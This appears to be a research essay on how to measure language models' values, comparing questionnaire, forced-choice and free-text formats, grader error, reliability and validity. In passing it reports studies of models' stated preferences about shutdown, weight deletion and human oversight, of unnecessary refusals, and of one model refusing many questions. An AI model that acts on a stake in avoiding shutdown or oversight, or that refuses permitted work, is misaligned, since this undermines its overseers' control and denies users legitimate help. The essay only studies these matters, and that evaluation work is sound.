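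Chat replies are also an appropriate test for this questionnaire because most of its statements are about chat. For example, a statement that the model gives more background than users ask for can be checked directly against its replies to users. The same replies would be a narrow test of a broad value such as security. Other researchers used quite different criteria, including reference letters, housing advice and card games, and also found weak links. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found weak links too when it compared 25 models' agreement with statements to their choices in scenarios based on those statements.

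However, the people and model judges rated replies to the same 20 requests, so their agreement shows that the ratings describe those replies well, not that the replies are typical of the model. The reliability estimates have the same limitation. Each model's human score rests on 7 to 19 different replies, and two ratings of one reply could end up in opposite halves of the split, so that anything peculiar to that reply would count as reliable. The true correction for a broader range of requests should be larger, though it still couldn't turn a negative correlation into a positive one.

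Evaluators also cannot learn much about models that act on their own from 20 requests for text. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) describes the values of autonomous agents as largely unexplored. A model that sounds cautious in a chat may still delete a file without asking, and none of the studies above tests whether questionnaires or chat ratings predict such actions.

The objection is strongest for guardedness. Only four of the 20 requests were meant to bring out caution, and on those four the correlation between self-description and human ratings was +.35 instead of −.14. That estimate is uncertain, with only six to nine ratings per model and an interval from −.05 to .62. Using only the relevant requests didn't help in general, as the average correlation across the five scales was .01. An earlier version of the paper also reported a positive correlation for guardedness, but it disappeared when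 Contreras corrected an error in how he had scored the reverse-keyed statements. The models' descriptions of their own caution may be inaccurate, or most of the requests may have given them no reason to show it.

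## When does the steadier format give the better measurement?

Free text isn't automatically the better format, because replies can be evasive or impossible to score, graders make mistakes, and open answers can shift with the wording too, as the water-quality survey showed. An unstable answer can also be worthless as evidence, even when the format is natural. If a model picks a different option whenever the options change places, the options' content didn't influence its choice, so the choice can't reveal a disposition.

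In an early example, *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on maternal and infant care questions, always with the right answer last, and swapped the first two options, both wrong. When options moved from second place to first, their share of the model's wrong answers rose from 33% to 83%. GPT-4's answers didn't change significantly on the two tests where it did best, so position seems to matter most when a model has little other basis for choosing. That may often be the case with value questions, because evaluators write them to have no clearly right option.

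### Errors in grading free text

A human or a second model has to judge a free reply before it can be scored. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of medical exam questions, used a model to match free answers to the original options, and the model's matches agreed with human judgment 95.5% of the time. Up to 10% of the answers in each dataset matched no option, so a second model judged whether they were correct. A medical expert reviewed 200 of these judgments and found about 81% fully correct, 7% partly acceptable and the rest wrong. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.33% agreement between people and its automatic scoring, which used a vote of three models for free answers.

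These graders could compare each reply with a correct answer. A grader of values instead has to decide which value a reply expresses, and Chetvergov and colleagues' main scorer found none in almost half of the free answers.

If a grader mislabels a random 5% of replies in each direction, a model that always gives the safe answer scores 95%, and a true difference of 20 points between two models shrinks to 18. Errors that aren't random do more damage. A grading model may mislabel one model's replies more often than another's because of their style, and it will usually repeat the mistake on similar replies. The resulting difference is format variance, which extra samples don't remove.

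The choice of grader can change a study's findings. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared a keyword search for refusals with a grading model on 11,622 replies. The two methods agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Relying on the keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

### Asking for a clear recommendation

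*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* combines free text with forced choice because models often hedged when they could reply freely. The researchers started with 260 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 that they could rephrase as advice. From these they produced 2,262 requests for advice, each with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one request, the user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule.

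Ten people judged which action was better in each scenario, and 25 models answered each scenario 20 times with the usual sampling randomness. The prompt limited replies to two sentences and required them to recommend exactly one action. Gemini 3 Flash then matched the replies to the actions. It could not match 4% of them, but the researchers agreed with its labels in all 100 cases they checked.

When most people agreed on an action, even leading models could favor the opposite one in 15% to 20% of scenarios. For example, all ten people would have waited before booking the trip, but Grok 4 advised booking it. When people were evenly divided, more than 91% of a model's replies to a scenario recommended the same action, on average. Across ten different models, an average of at least 83% of replies agreed, compared with the 62% of ten coin flips that would land on the more common side on average.

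The researchers argue that a model that hedges often still has an inclination, which a user could draw out. They treat their prompt as a stand-in for a user who insists on a clear answer. The high agreement between repeated replies shows that the models weren't making a new guess each time. But a fixed tie-breaker, such as choosing whichever action the user mentions last, would produce the same agreement, and the paper describes no test with the actions in reverse order.

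This could affect one of the main findings. In scenarios that divided people, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time, although all 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale. If the scenarios tend to mention the impulsive action in the same position, a bias toward that position could explain some of the mismatch.

Reversing the actions would be a first test of whether forced choice brings out an existing inclination, and comparing forced answers with natural ones would be a more direct test. An evaluator could collect the hedged replies and ask people who haven't seen the forced answers which action each reply slightly favors. If the inclination already exists, their judgments should match the forced answers well above chance, especially where the forced answers are most consistent. The evaluator could also let a model reply naturally and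 then have the user ask, "Which would you choose?" If the answers often differed from the forced ones, the forced-choice instructions would probably be shaping the recommendation. An inclination should also change at some point as the facts change, for example as the trip becomes more expensive.

Even if these tests failed, the format would still measure what models recommend to users who demand a choice, but it wouldn't show what lies behind a hedged reply.

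### Less biased answers or an easier test?

BBQ is a test of social bias in which a model answers questions about short passages. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the unbiased reply is that nobody can tell. Gringras gave 60 BBQ items and 70 items on sycophancy to five models, once with answer options and once without. In the sycophancy items, a user reveals their views and then asks for the model's opinion. Each model answered every item in two setups, one with a single call and one that combined several calls. The scores are the percentage of unbiased or non-sycophantic answers:

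| Test and format | Average | Lowest model | Highest model | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, multiple choice | 94.3 | 90.0 (GPT-5.2) | 96.7 (DeepSeek V3.2) | 6.7 |
| BBQ, open-ended | 99.2 | 97.5 (Llama 4) | 100.0 (DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6) | 2.5 |
| Sycophancy, multiple choice | 33.7 | 15.0 (Llama 4) | 57.1 (GPT-5.2) | 42.1 |
| Sycophancy, open-ended | 53.3 | 29.3 (Llama 4) | 75.0 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 45.7 |

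The BBQ models look better and more alike in the open format. Multiple choice may have caused errors unrelated to bias, or the open format may have been too easy to reveal differences.

Chance could explain most of the spread in both formats. If all five models had the same true rate and every answer were independent, they would typically differ by about 5 points in multiple choice and 2 in the open format. The observed spreads were eight answers out of 120 in multiple choice and three in the open format. Sixty items are therefore too few to show that multiple choice detected real differences that the open format missed.

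Some of the multiple-choice errors may also reflect excessive caution or poor reading more than bias. On the 28 items where the passage contains the answer, models were right 91.1% of the time in multiple choice and 99.3% in the open format. These items account for almost four fifths of the gap between the formats, and an error on them could be an unnecessary "can't tell".

The open format may have benefited from a lenient grader. A language model reviewed 30 of the open BBQ answers and found none that the grader had wrongly accepted, but a sample of 30 can't rule out an error rate of up to 10%, twice the size of the gap. An earlier post about the experiment, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, argued against leniency because open-ended scores were 9.2 points lower than multiple-choice scores on MMLU and almost the same on a test of facts about AI. But each test had its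 own grading instructions, so the grader could have been strict about facts and still lenient about bias. Gringras now attributes the gap to the whole procedure, including the scoring.

Multiple choice can have scoring errors too. The earlier post gave the BBQ average in that format as 83.0%, with a spread of 8.4 points. That average was later revised while the open-ended average stayed the same, so the revision alone removed over two thirds of the original gap between the formats. Gringras also found a software bug that had created a false 48-point gap on the test of AI facts. Such a bug gives the same wrong result on every run, so a stability check wouldn't find it.

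The BBQ results therefore don't show which format is more valid. The open format is closer to ordinary use, but scores of 97.5% to 100% leave almost no room for differences. Harder open questions would help, as would an independent check such as résumé screening. If models with perfect scores still showed bias there, the open test would have been too easy.

Sycophancy gives clearer evidence that the format matters. GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 points in multiple choice and trailed it by 15 in the open format. That swing is about 2.6 standard errors even if the second setup added no information. It happened possibly because the model sees the agreeable answer in multiple choice but has to write its own in the open format. The models' scores spanned more than 40 points in both formats, so an evaluator couldn't have used the spread to decide which ranking to trust.

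### Questions with an answer key

It is easier to check whether steadier answers are better when the questions have right answers. Cocchieri and colleagues argue that "only consistent predictions make correctness meaningful", because a model that changes its answer after a trivial edit can't be relied on. They gave 11 models each exam question in seven versions:

- the original multiple-choice question
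- the right option moved to position D
- no labels on the options
- Roman numerals as labels
- an instruction to pick the three wrong options
- "None of the provided options" in place of the right one
- an open question without options

They counted how often a model gave the same answer in all seven versions and how often it was right in all seven. Dividing the second figure by the first gives roughly the share of consistent answers that were correct:

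| Model | Average accuracy | Same answer in all versions | Right in all versions | Consistent answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 62.8% | 58.0% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 39.8% | 35.8% | 90% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 57.1% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 17.3% | 8.9% | 51% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 53% |

For the larger models, consistency was a good sign that an answer was right, but it was a very weak one for Llama 3 8B and MedGemma, whose consistent answers were correct about as often as their answers overall.

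The design may contribute to this because it makes it easier to be consistently wrong than consistently right. When "None of the provided options" replaces the right answer, a model that favors a wrong option can keep choosing it, but a model that would have chosen the right answer has to detect that it is missing.

Requiring consistency did expose one kind of undeserved success, answering correctly without seeing the question. Cocchieri and colleagues showed three of the most consistent models only the answer options. The models typically scored 40% to 50%, compared with 25% for guessing, but were right in every version of a question less than 10% of the time. Some of that drop comes from the test's design, because a model that can't see the question can hardly tell when the right answer is missing.

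Agreement between formats is also useful because a model can get a question right in a single format by luck. Liu and colleagues rewrote 11,842 exam questions as multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, each in three wordings. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right. A model guessing at random would solve half of the true/false questions and about 16% of the four-option multiple-choice questions. It would therefore solve about 58% of the questions in at least one format, but almost none in all four.

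Before extra training, GLM4-9B solved 12.08% of the questions in all four formats. Training it on all four raised this to 19.61%. A similar amount of training on multiple choice alone mainly improved multiple-choice scores and left consistency across formats largely unchanged. A higher score in one format therefore may not mean that a model can use its knowledge in others.

Giving the same answer to an identical question is weaker evidence. In 2024, Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each of 100 medical questions five times. Consistency correlated with accuracy at only .32 in multiple choice and .42 in longer answers. They correctly concluded that higher consistency doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, but with 100 questions both correlations are clearly above zero, so more consistent answers did tend to be right more often. The model was consistent on most questions, which may have kept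 the correlations low.

The longer answers were steadier than multiple choice once the researchers had grouped replies with the same meaning, so selecting for stability doesn't always favor multiple choice.

### Stability relative to differences between models

Developers often decide which data to train a large model on by first training small models on each candidate dataset and comparing their benchmark scores. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied which benchmarks are useful for this. They compared how far a benchmark separates models with how much its scores fluctuate late in training:

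signal = (highest model's score − lowest model's score) ÷ average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few saved versions ÷ its average score

For every pair among 25 datasets, they then checked whether the small models ranked in the same order as billion-parameter models trained on the same data. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of .79 with the share of pairs in the right order. Signal alone and noise alone both predicted this share poorly. HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, had little noise, but the models' scores were also very close together, so an evaluator who looked only for steady scores would have overrated it.

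Selecting by the ratio improved some benchmarks. Keeping only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest ratios raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by 2.6 percentage points. Heineman and colleagues also suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of poor questions. The support for this is weak: of 20 subjects with many errors in their answer keys, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, and about seven would be there by chance.

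The researchers also replaced the usual scores, such as accuracy, with a measure of the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. This ordered more pairs correctly on 90% of the benchmarks. On the mathematics test Minerva MATH, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 51% to 90%. But a higher ratio did not always bring better predictions. On SQuAD, a reading test, the ratio rose from 23.8 to 29.0, while the error in predicting a larger model's score grew from 7.6% to 27.8%.

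An outside target matters even more for value tests, because their signal includes format variance. A questionnaire without reverse-keyed items can have an excellent ratio just because models differ in response bias. Nguyen and Ahmad's filter for survey questions has the same weakness.

The target must also not share the test's flaws. Heineman and colleagues predict the ranking of larger models on the same benchmark, which suits developers who want to forecast benchmark scores. However, if small and large models learn the same trick for multiple-choice questions from a dataset, the forecast will be accurate even though the benchmark partly measures the trick. For a test of models' values, people's ratings of how the models behave on a separate task would be a safer target.

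### Conditions for selecting by stability

By the earlier formula for validity, format A is more valid than format B when its advantage in reliability outweighs any disadvantage in the disposition's share of the repeatable differences:

reliability of A ÷ reliability of B > B's share ÷ A's share

In the earlier worked example, the two formats had reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.60, so the steadier one would be more valid if its share were more than two thirds of the other's. With six samples per question, the reliabilities rise to 0.98 and 0.90, and the steadier format would need more than about 92% of the other's share. Selecting for reliability is therefore most defensible when extra samples are expensive, such as when people have to grade every reply.

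The shares are most likely to be similar when the candidates are variants of one format, such as two wordings of the same forced choice. Picking the steadier wording may then mainly reduce noise. Moving from free text to forced choice changes much more, including whether the model can hedge, so the evaluator has no reason to assume the shares stay the same.

The kinds of changes that the answers have to withstand also matter. A stability test that includes negated statements, as Ceron and colleagues' filter did, gives less credit to habits such as always answering "yes". If the purpose is to compare models, their scores must still differ after the selection.

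Stability is a better guide when the model will work in the same format as the test. A model that sorts job applications into "interview" and "reject" makes forced choices in its work. If swapping the order of the two labels changes its decision on an application, that is a fault in the model's work as well as in the measurement.

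## How can a format be chosen for both validity and reliability?

Since extra samples remove random error but not a format's repeatable effects, it makes sense to choose a format for validity first and pay for reliability afterwards, in five steps:

1. Name the disposition and say what the score is for.
2. Drop or repair formats in which answers don't reverse when the item reverses, or don't change when relevant facts change.
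3. Compare the remaining formats with a criterion or, if none exists, with each other.
4. Make the chosen format more reliable with more items, wordings and samples.
5. Report refusals next to the score instead of inside it.

### What is the score for?

A claim about what users see in a chat calls for a different format than a claim about how a model sorts job applications. OpenAI chose its format for realism in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It argues that multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass cover only "a narrow slice of everyday use", so it instead wrote about 500 open-ended questions on 100 topics from five political angles, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative.

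A grading model scored each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason. This score measures how far replies depart from OpenAI's standard of objectivity. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model leans left or right would need a different score.

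Realistic questions don't guarantee accurate grades. In OpenAI's bias evaluation, the grader was GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the models evaluated. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero for bias. OpenAI reports that bias scores fell by about 30% with GPT-5, but it gives no figure for how closely the grader agrees with people, which a reader would need to judge that drop.

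### Screening out formats

Reverse-keyed items and swapped options show whether answers depend on the content. Scope and price tests show whether answers respond to facts that should matter. Evaluators can sometimes repair a format that fails these tests. If models favor the second option, presenting both orders and averaging the results cancels a constant preference for that position. But if a model answers "yes" to everything, averaging across items and their reversed versions gives a midpoint that isn't evidence of its values.

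To compare models, the evaluator should keep or drop a format for all of them. Dropping it only for the models that fail would recreate CDEval's problem, in which each model takes a different mixture of tests. If two models out of twenty fail, the evaluator can keep the format and list those two as having no usable score.

A format can pass these tests and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a model that always gives the more socially desirable answer will also reverse its answer when the item is reversed.

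### Two traits and two methods

A criterion, such as the human ratings in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, helps catch such cases. But many values have no accepted criterion, and one could object that step 3 is impossible for them.

Psychologists had the same problem with personality traits. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to assess measures without treating any one method as the truth. They described reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ways. Since two methods can agree because they share a bias, an evaluator needs at least two traits as well as two methods. The *multitrait-multimethod matrix* contains the correlations between all the scores.

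One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey, who measured several traits with ratings by classmates and with a word-association test. These are the results for two of the traits, with reliabilities in parentheses and correlations between two measures of the same trait in bold:

| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, association | Honesty, association |
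|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | .74 | (.80) | | |
| Courtesy, association | **.13** | .14 | (.28) | |
| Honesty, association | .06 | **.12** | .27 | (.38) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- The bold correlations should be clearly above zero and reasonably large.
- They should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods (.14 and .06).
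- They should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method (.74 and .27).
- The traits should be related to each other in a similar pattern whichever methods are used.

The scores for courtesy and honesty fail the first three. An evaluator who selected by reliability would choose the classmates' ratings, but the classmates hardly distinguished the two traits. Correcting for random error with Spearman's formula raises the correlation of .74 to .91. The association test was much less reliable, but that doesn't explain why the methods disagreed, because the same correction raises the bold correlations only to .27 and .22.

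Language models can do better on these requirements, at least when they play characters. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) measured six traits by three methods, with 75 characters for each combination of model and way of constructing the characters. Scores for the same trait from different methods had an average correlation of .73, and 68% of 360 tests met all of the first three requirements. Comparing models is harder, because their dispositions may differ less than those of invented characters.

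### Fifty-six benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied similar reasoning to existing tests. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labeled each benchmark with a concept it was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They set aside four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four with formatting problems. For the other 48, they checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks with different labels did.

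The safety benchmarks often failed the first check. Rankings on tests of bias or refusal frequently had a near-zero or negative correlation with rankings on other tests of the same concept. The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, in that tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as with other tests of reasoning. The two labels may therefore not describe distinct abilities.

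Desai and colleagues then examined the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which used several scoring formats. A shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they grouped the formats into just two categories, tests scored by a model judge and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer helped predict similar rankings.

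These coefficients are hard to interpret because the benchmarks weren't designed to test every concept in every format. If most refusal tests use a model judge and most reasoning tests don't, an effect of the concept can look like an effect of the format. One multiple-choice refusal test is more telling because its rankings resembled those on other multiple-choice tests more than those on free-response tests of refusal.

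The comparison can also suggest that a benchmark is mislabeled. Developers often report accuracy on BBQ as their only measure of bias when they release a model. But rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). When a passage doesn't say who is strong, a model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. By contrast, OR-Bench, a test of unnecessary refusals, fitted its own label far better than any of three capability labels.

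Comparing a test with a group of tests avoids relying on one doubtful standard, but the other tests in the group may be doubtful too. The bias tests agree only weakly with one another, so almost any test that depends on general ability could agree more with the reasoning tests than with the bias tests. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove general ability from the scores. Their result is good evidence that BBQ accuracy depends on reasoning, but weaker evidence that it doesn't measure bias.

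### A measure of quality

In 1991, the survey researchers Willem Saris and Frank Andrews turned the matrix into a statistical model that gives each question a quality score. Felderer, Repke and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions*, describe it in terms that match T, M and E, the parts of the score variance due to the disposition, the format and random error:

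quality = reliability × disposition's share of the stable variance

quality = (T + M) ÷ (T + M + E) × T ÷ (T + M) = T ÷ (T + M + E)

Survey researchers call the second factor "validity", using the word more narrowly than usual. Quality is the square of the validity coefficient from the earlier worked example. Format A was more reliable in that example, but its quality is only 0.90 × 0.22 = 0.20, compared with 0.60 × 0.83 = 0.50 for format B.

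An evaluator can't observe T and M directly, but a second disposition makes it possible to estimate them. Suppose the evaluator uses both formats to measure another disposition that is unrelated to the first, and each format affects both dispositions in the same way. If the effects of A and B are also unrelated to each other, the correlations would be:

| Correlation | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
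| Same disposition, measured twice (reliability) | .90 | .60 |
| Two unrelated dispositions | .70 | .10 |
| Difference (quality) | .20 | .50 |

Unrelated dispositions shouldn't correlate, so the .70 correlation in format A must come from the format. These figures show that format A is less valid, which the .32 correlation between the two formats could not show.

If the dispositions are related, the evaluator has to divide the difference by 1 minus their true correlation. To estimate that correlation, the evaluator can use the results across formats and divide the correlation between different dispositions by the correlation for the same disposition. For example, if the true correlation is .50, the two dispositions would correlate at .80 in format A, and the format's quality would again be (.90 − .80) ÷ .50 = .20.

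Real data rarely fit such simple assumptions. Survey researchers commonly use three traits and three methods, and even then the calculations can fail. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, note that the standard statistical model often yields no solution or impossible negative variances, even on data simulated to fit it. Small samples of models also make the resulting quality scores rough. With 25 models, an observed correlation of .32 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.09 to .63.

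High quality in this sense doesn't guarantee that a question covers the intended concept. GESIS's *FAQ* on its Survey Quality Predictor, a tool that estimates the quality of new survey questions, gives the example of measuring job satisfaction by asking people whether they would choose the same job again. They may also be thinking of other jobs they could have had. The predictor was trained on more than 6,000 questions from over 600 experiments, and its most useful inputs included the topic, the number of answer categories and the order of the labels. A similar tool for language models would need its own experiments, because these data show only how people react to a question.

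### Repeats or wordings?

After choosing a format, the evaluator can work on its reliability. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates random error into several sources by varying each one in a planned design. If an evaluator asks each item in w wordings and repeats each wording r times, the error in a comparison between models is:

error variance = W ÷ w + R ÷ (w × r)

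W is the variance that arises because which models score better depends on the wording, and R is the variance between repeats. With 12 calls per item, w × r is always 12, so the second term stays the same however the evaluator divides the calls. The first term falls as the number of wordings rises. Asking 12 wordings once each is therefore at least as good as any other division, while asking one wording 12 times leaves all of W in the score. Repeats are still useful in a pilot. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs because a single run can't show how much noise it contains.

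*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the difference with simulated data in which language models rate how appropriate students' written requests are. The models are raters here, but the calculation is the same. Repeated ratings with one prompt and one model agreed at about .93. When other prompts and models counted as equally acceptable, the reliability of a single rating was only .74. Five repeats raised it to .78, four prompt wordings to .84, and two wordings with each of two models to .88.

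The best way to divide a fixed number of model calls depends on where the error comes from. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared several ways on MMLU, the general knowledge test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a pilot. That plan added new questions first, and new wordings only when the questions ran out. On a safety benchmark, the choice of model judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and wording for less than 0.5%, so extra calls were better used on more judges than on more wordings.

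Wordings are interchangeable only if they measure the same thing. Messing requires them to keep the task, answer format and scoring method constant, and Kishore treats a paraphrase that changes what is measured as a different instrument. Moving from a rating scale to free text would break both rules.

Adding more wordings also can't remove a bias that all the wordings share. Kishore deliberately made the simulated models favor long answers. Averaging four wordings and three models still gave a reliability of .93 and a correlation of .88 with human ratings, so the bias wasn't visible in either figure. It showed up only when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human scores grew with answer length. An evaluator who suspects a particular bias has to test for it separately.

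### Is reliability necessary at all?

In 1994, the education researcher Pamela Moss asked whether there can be validity without reliability. She was concerned with assessments such as student portfolios, where requiring independent scores to agree can favor standardized tests over richer evidence. She proposed that informed readers instead interpret the whole body of work together and debate what it shows.

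Mislevy, who insists on credible evidence but not on particular coefficients, replied that a conclusion drawn from misleading or unrepresentative observations may happen to be correct but isn't valid. Two people who read an AI agent's logs may score it differently and still reach a well-supported account by discussing what it did. But if they read only one unusual log, their agreement would be little evidence of how well the agent usually performs. Low agreement is therefore a reason to examine a rich format more closely, but not always to drop it.

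### Five ways to ask about preferences

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied generalizability theory to different formats. The study asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, losing memory between conversations and human oversight. Each model answered through five formats, with five repeats:

- choosing between two described outcomes
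- predicting which of two outcomes it would choose
- collecting points at a rising cost described in numbers, until it stops
- doing the same with the cost described in words
- stating the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another

Hung put the scores on a common scale and divided up their variance. The calculation needed a score in every cell, which left only five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

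| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Some outcomes score higher for all models and formats | 17.9% |
| Formats rank the outcomes differently for all models | 29.7% |
| Models rank the outcomes differently in every format | 2.7% |
| Models rank the outcomes differently, depending on the format | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeats | 31.1% |

The third and fourth rows contain the stable differences between models. Of these, 87.6% depended on the format and 12.4% carried over across formats. In simulated data with no format effect, the same method attributed an average of 27.8% to the format, and rarely more than 36.5%, so the method alone doesn't explain the 87.6%.

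A single answer in one of these formats has an average reliability of 0.41. If the part that carries over between formats is the disposition, it makes up only 0.12 of the stable variance, so quality is 0.05, a quarter of format A's. Repeating the question indefinitely would raise quality only to 0.12. Hung's projections for ten calls per outcome show the same limit. Ten repeats in one format would give a reliability across formats of 0.11, five repeats in each of two formats would give 0.18, and one call in each of ten formats would give 0.35.

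The format that asked for a trading rate would have failed a sensitivity test, because Claude Opus 4.8 answered exactly zero on every item that could be scored and Gemini did so on 96%. Including this format doesn't explain the main result, though. When Hung left out one format at a time, the share attributed to format stayed between 81% and 93%.

Hung estimates that a reliability of 0.80 would take about 38 formats. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on five formats, some of them near-duplicates. Choosing and predicting a choice gave almost identical average rankings (.99), and the two point-collecting tasks also agreed well (.86). Choosing had almost no correlation with the numerical version of the point task (.01) and correlated negatively with the verbal version (−.29). Hung had to write some of the verbal version's wording and could not completely rule out that its scale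 was reversed.

Reliability also varied by outcome. Across the five formats, it was 0.89 for human oversight but zero for four outcomes, including memory between conversations and deletion of the model's weights. The 0.89 is probably somewhat inflated because it is the highest of 15 estimates from five models. Still, the wide range suggests that evaluators should check each disposition separately and not expect one format to suit them all.

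### Should evaluators combine formats?

Formats may disagree because they measure different dispositions. A person can prefer tea to coffee but be unwilling to pay much for either. Similarly, a choice between two outcomes shows which one a model ranks higher, while the point task shows how many points it will give up. Averaging the two results may produce a score that measures neither disposition.

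Marsh and colleagues make a similar argument about people. They analyzed data on 18,047 students' achievement and attitudes, such as interest and enjoyment, in five school subjects, including mathematics and biology. A researcher who treats the school subject as merely a method would count a student's greater interest in biology than in mathematics as a method effect, although the difference is real.

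An evaluator can test which explanation fits by checking what the part of the score specific to forced choice predicts. If it predicts what a model does when an application makes it choose, it is useful information about the model. If it mainly predicts scores on unrelated forced-choice tests, it is format variance. Only the part that the formats share supports a general claim about the model's values. Without evidence of a shared part, it is better to report each format separately and limit each claim to its format, for example to what a model picks when it has to choose.

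### Keeping refusals separate

Refusals can depend on the combination of model and format, so an overall refusal rate isn't enough for choosing a format. In Hung's study, the trading-rate format produced refusals in 8.6% of calls and usable answers in 71.9%, while the point task with verbal costs produced 92.3% usable answers. Claude refused 18.4% of all its questions, and no other model refused more than 1.3%. Together, these figures imply that Claude refused more than half of its 300 trading-rate questions, which neither Claude's overall rate nor the format's rate shows on its own.

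The missing answers also kept Claude and two older models, Hermes and Llama, out of Hung's main calculation, because these models lacked scores in some cells. The 87.6% therefore describes only models that answered nearly everything.

Graders can also miss refusals. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a test in which GPT-5 graded pairs of replies for even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply seemed helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. OpenAI's evaluation reduces this risk by grading unjustified political refusals as a separate kind of bias. Evaluators should publish these grades separately for each model, because a combined score can't distinguish a model that refuses from one that takes sides.

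### The cost of crossed designs

Testing every disposition in every format multiplies the work. When the subjects are people, it also lengthens interviews and makes respondents more likely to tire or remember earlier answers. Survey researchers therefore use what Felderer and colleagues call a split-ballot design, in which each group of respondents answers only some versions of the questions and a statistical model estimates the missing comparisons.

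Language models don't get tired, and calls to them can be quick. Hung's 11,528 calls took 102 minutes. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors for their benchmarks, but they published the results, so a developer can run a new test on some of the same models and compare the rankings. Messing found that a small pilot led to broadly the same recommendations about how to allocate calls as a full run eight times as large.

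Human grading remains expensive, so evaluators can borrow the split-ballot idea and have people grade only some of the replies in each format. A shortage of different models is harder to solve. Extra calls make each model's score more precise, but five models still provide only five data points for a correlation between formats. Evaluators could add models they have fine-tuned toward known values. These models would also provide a partial criterion for validity, because a valid format should detect the difference the training produced.
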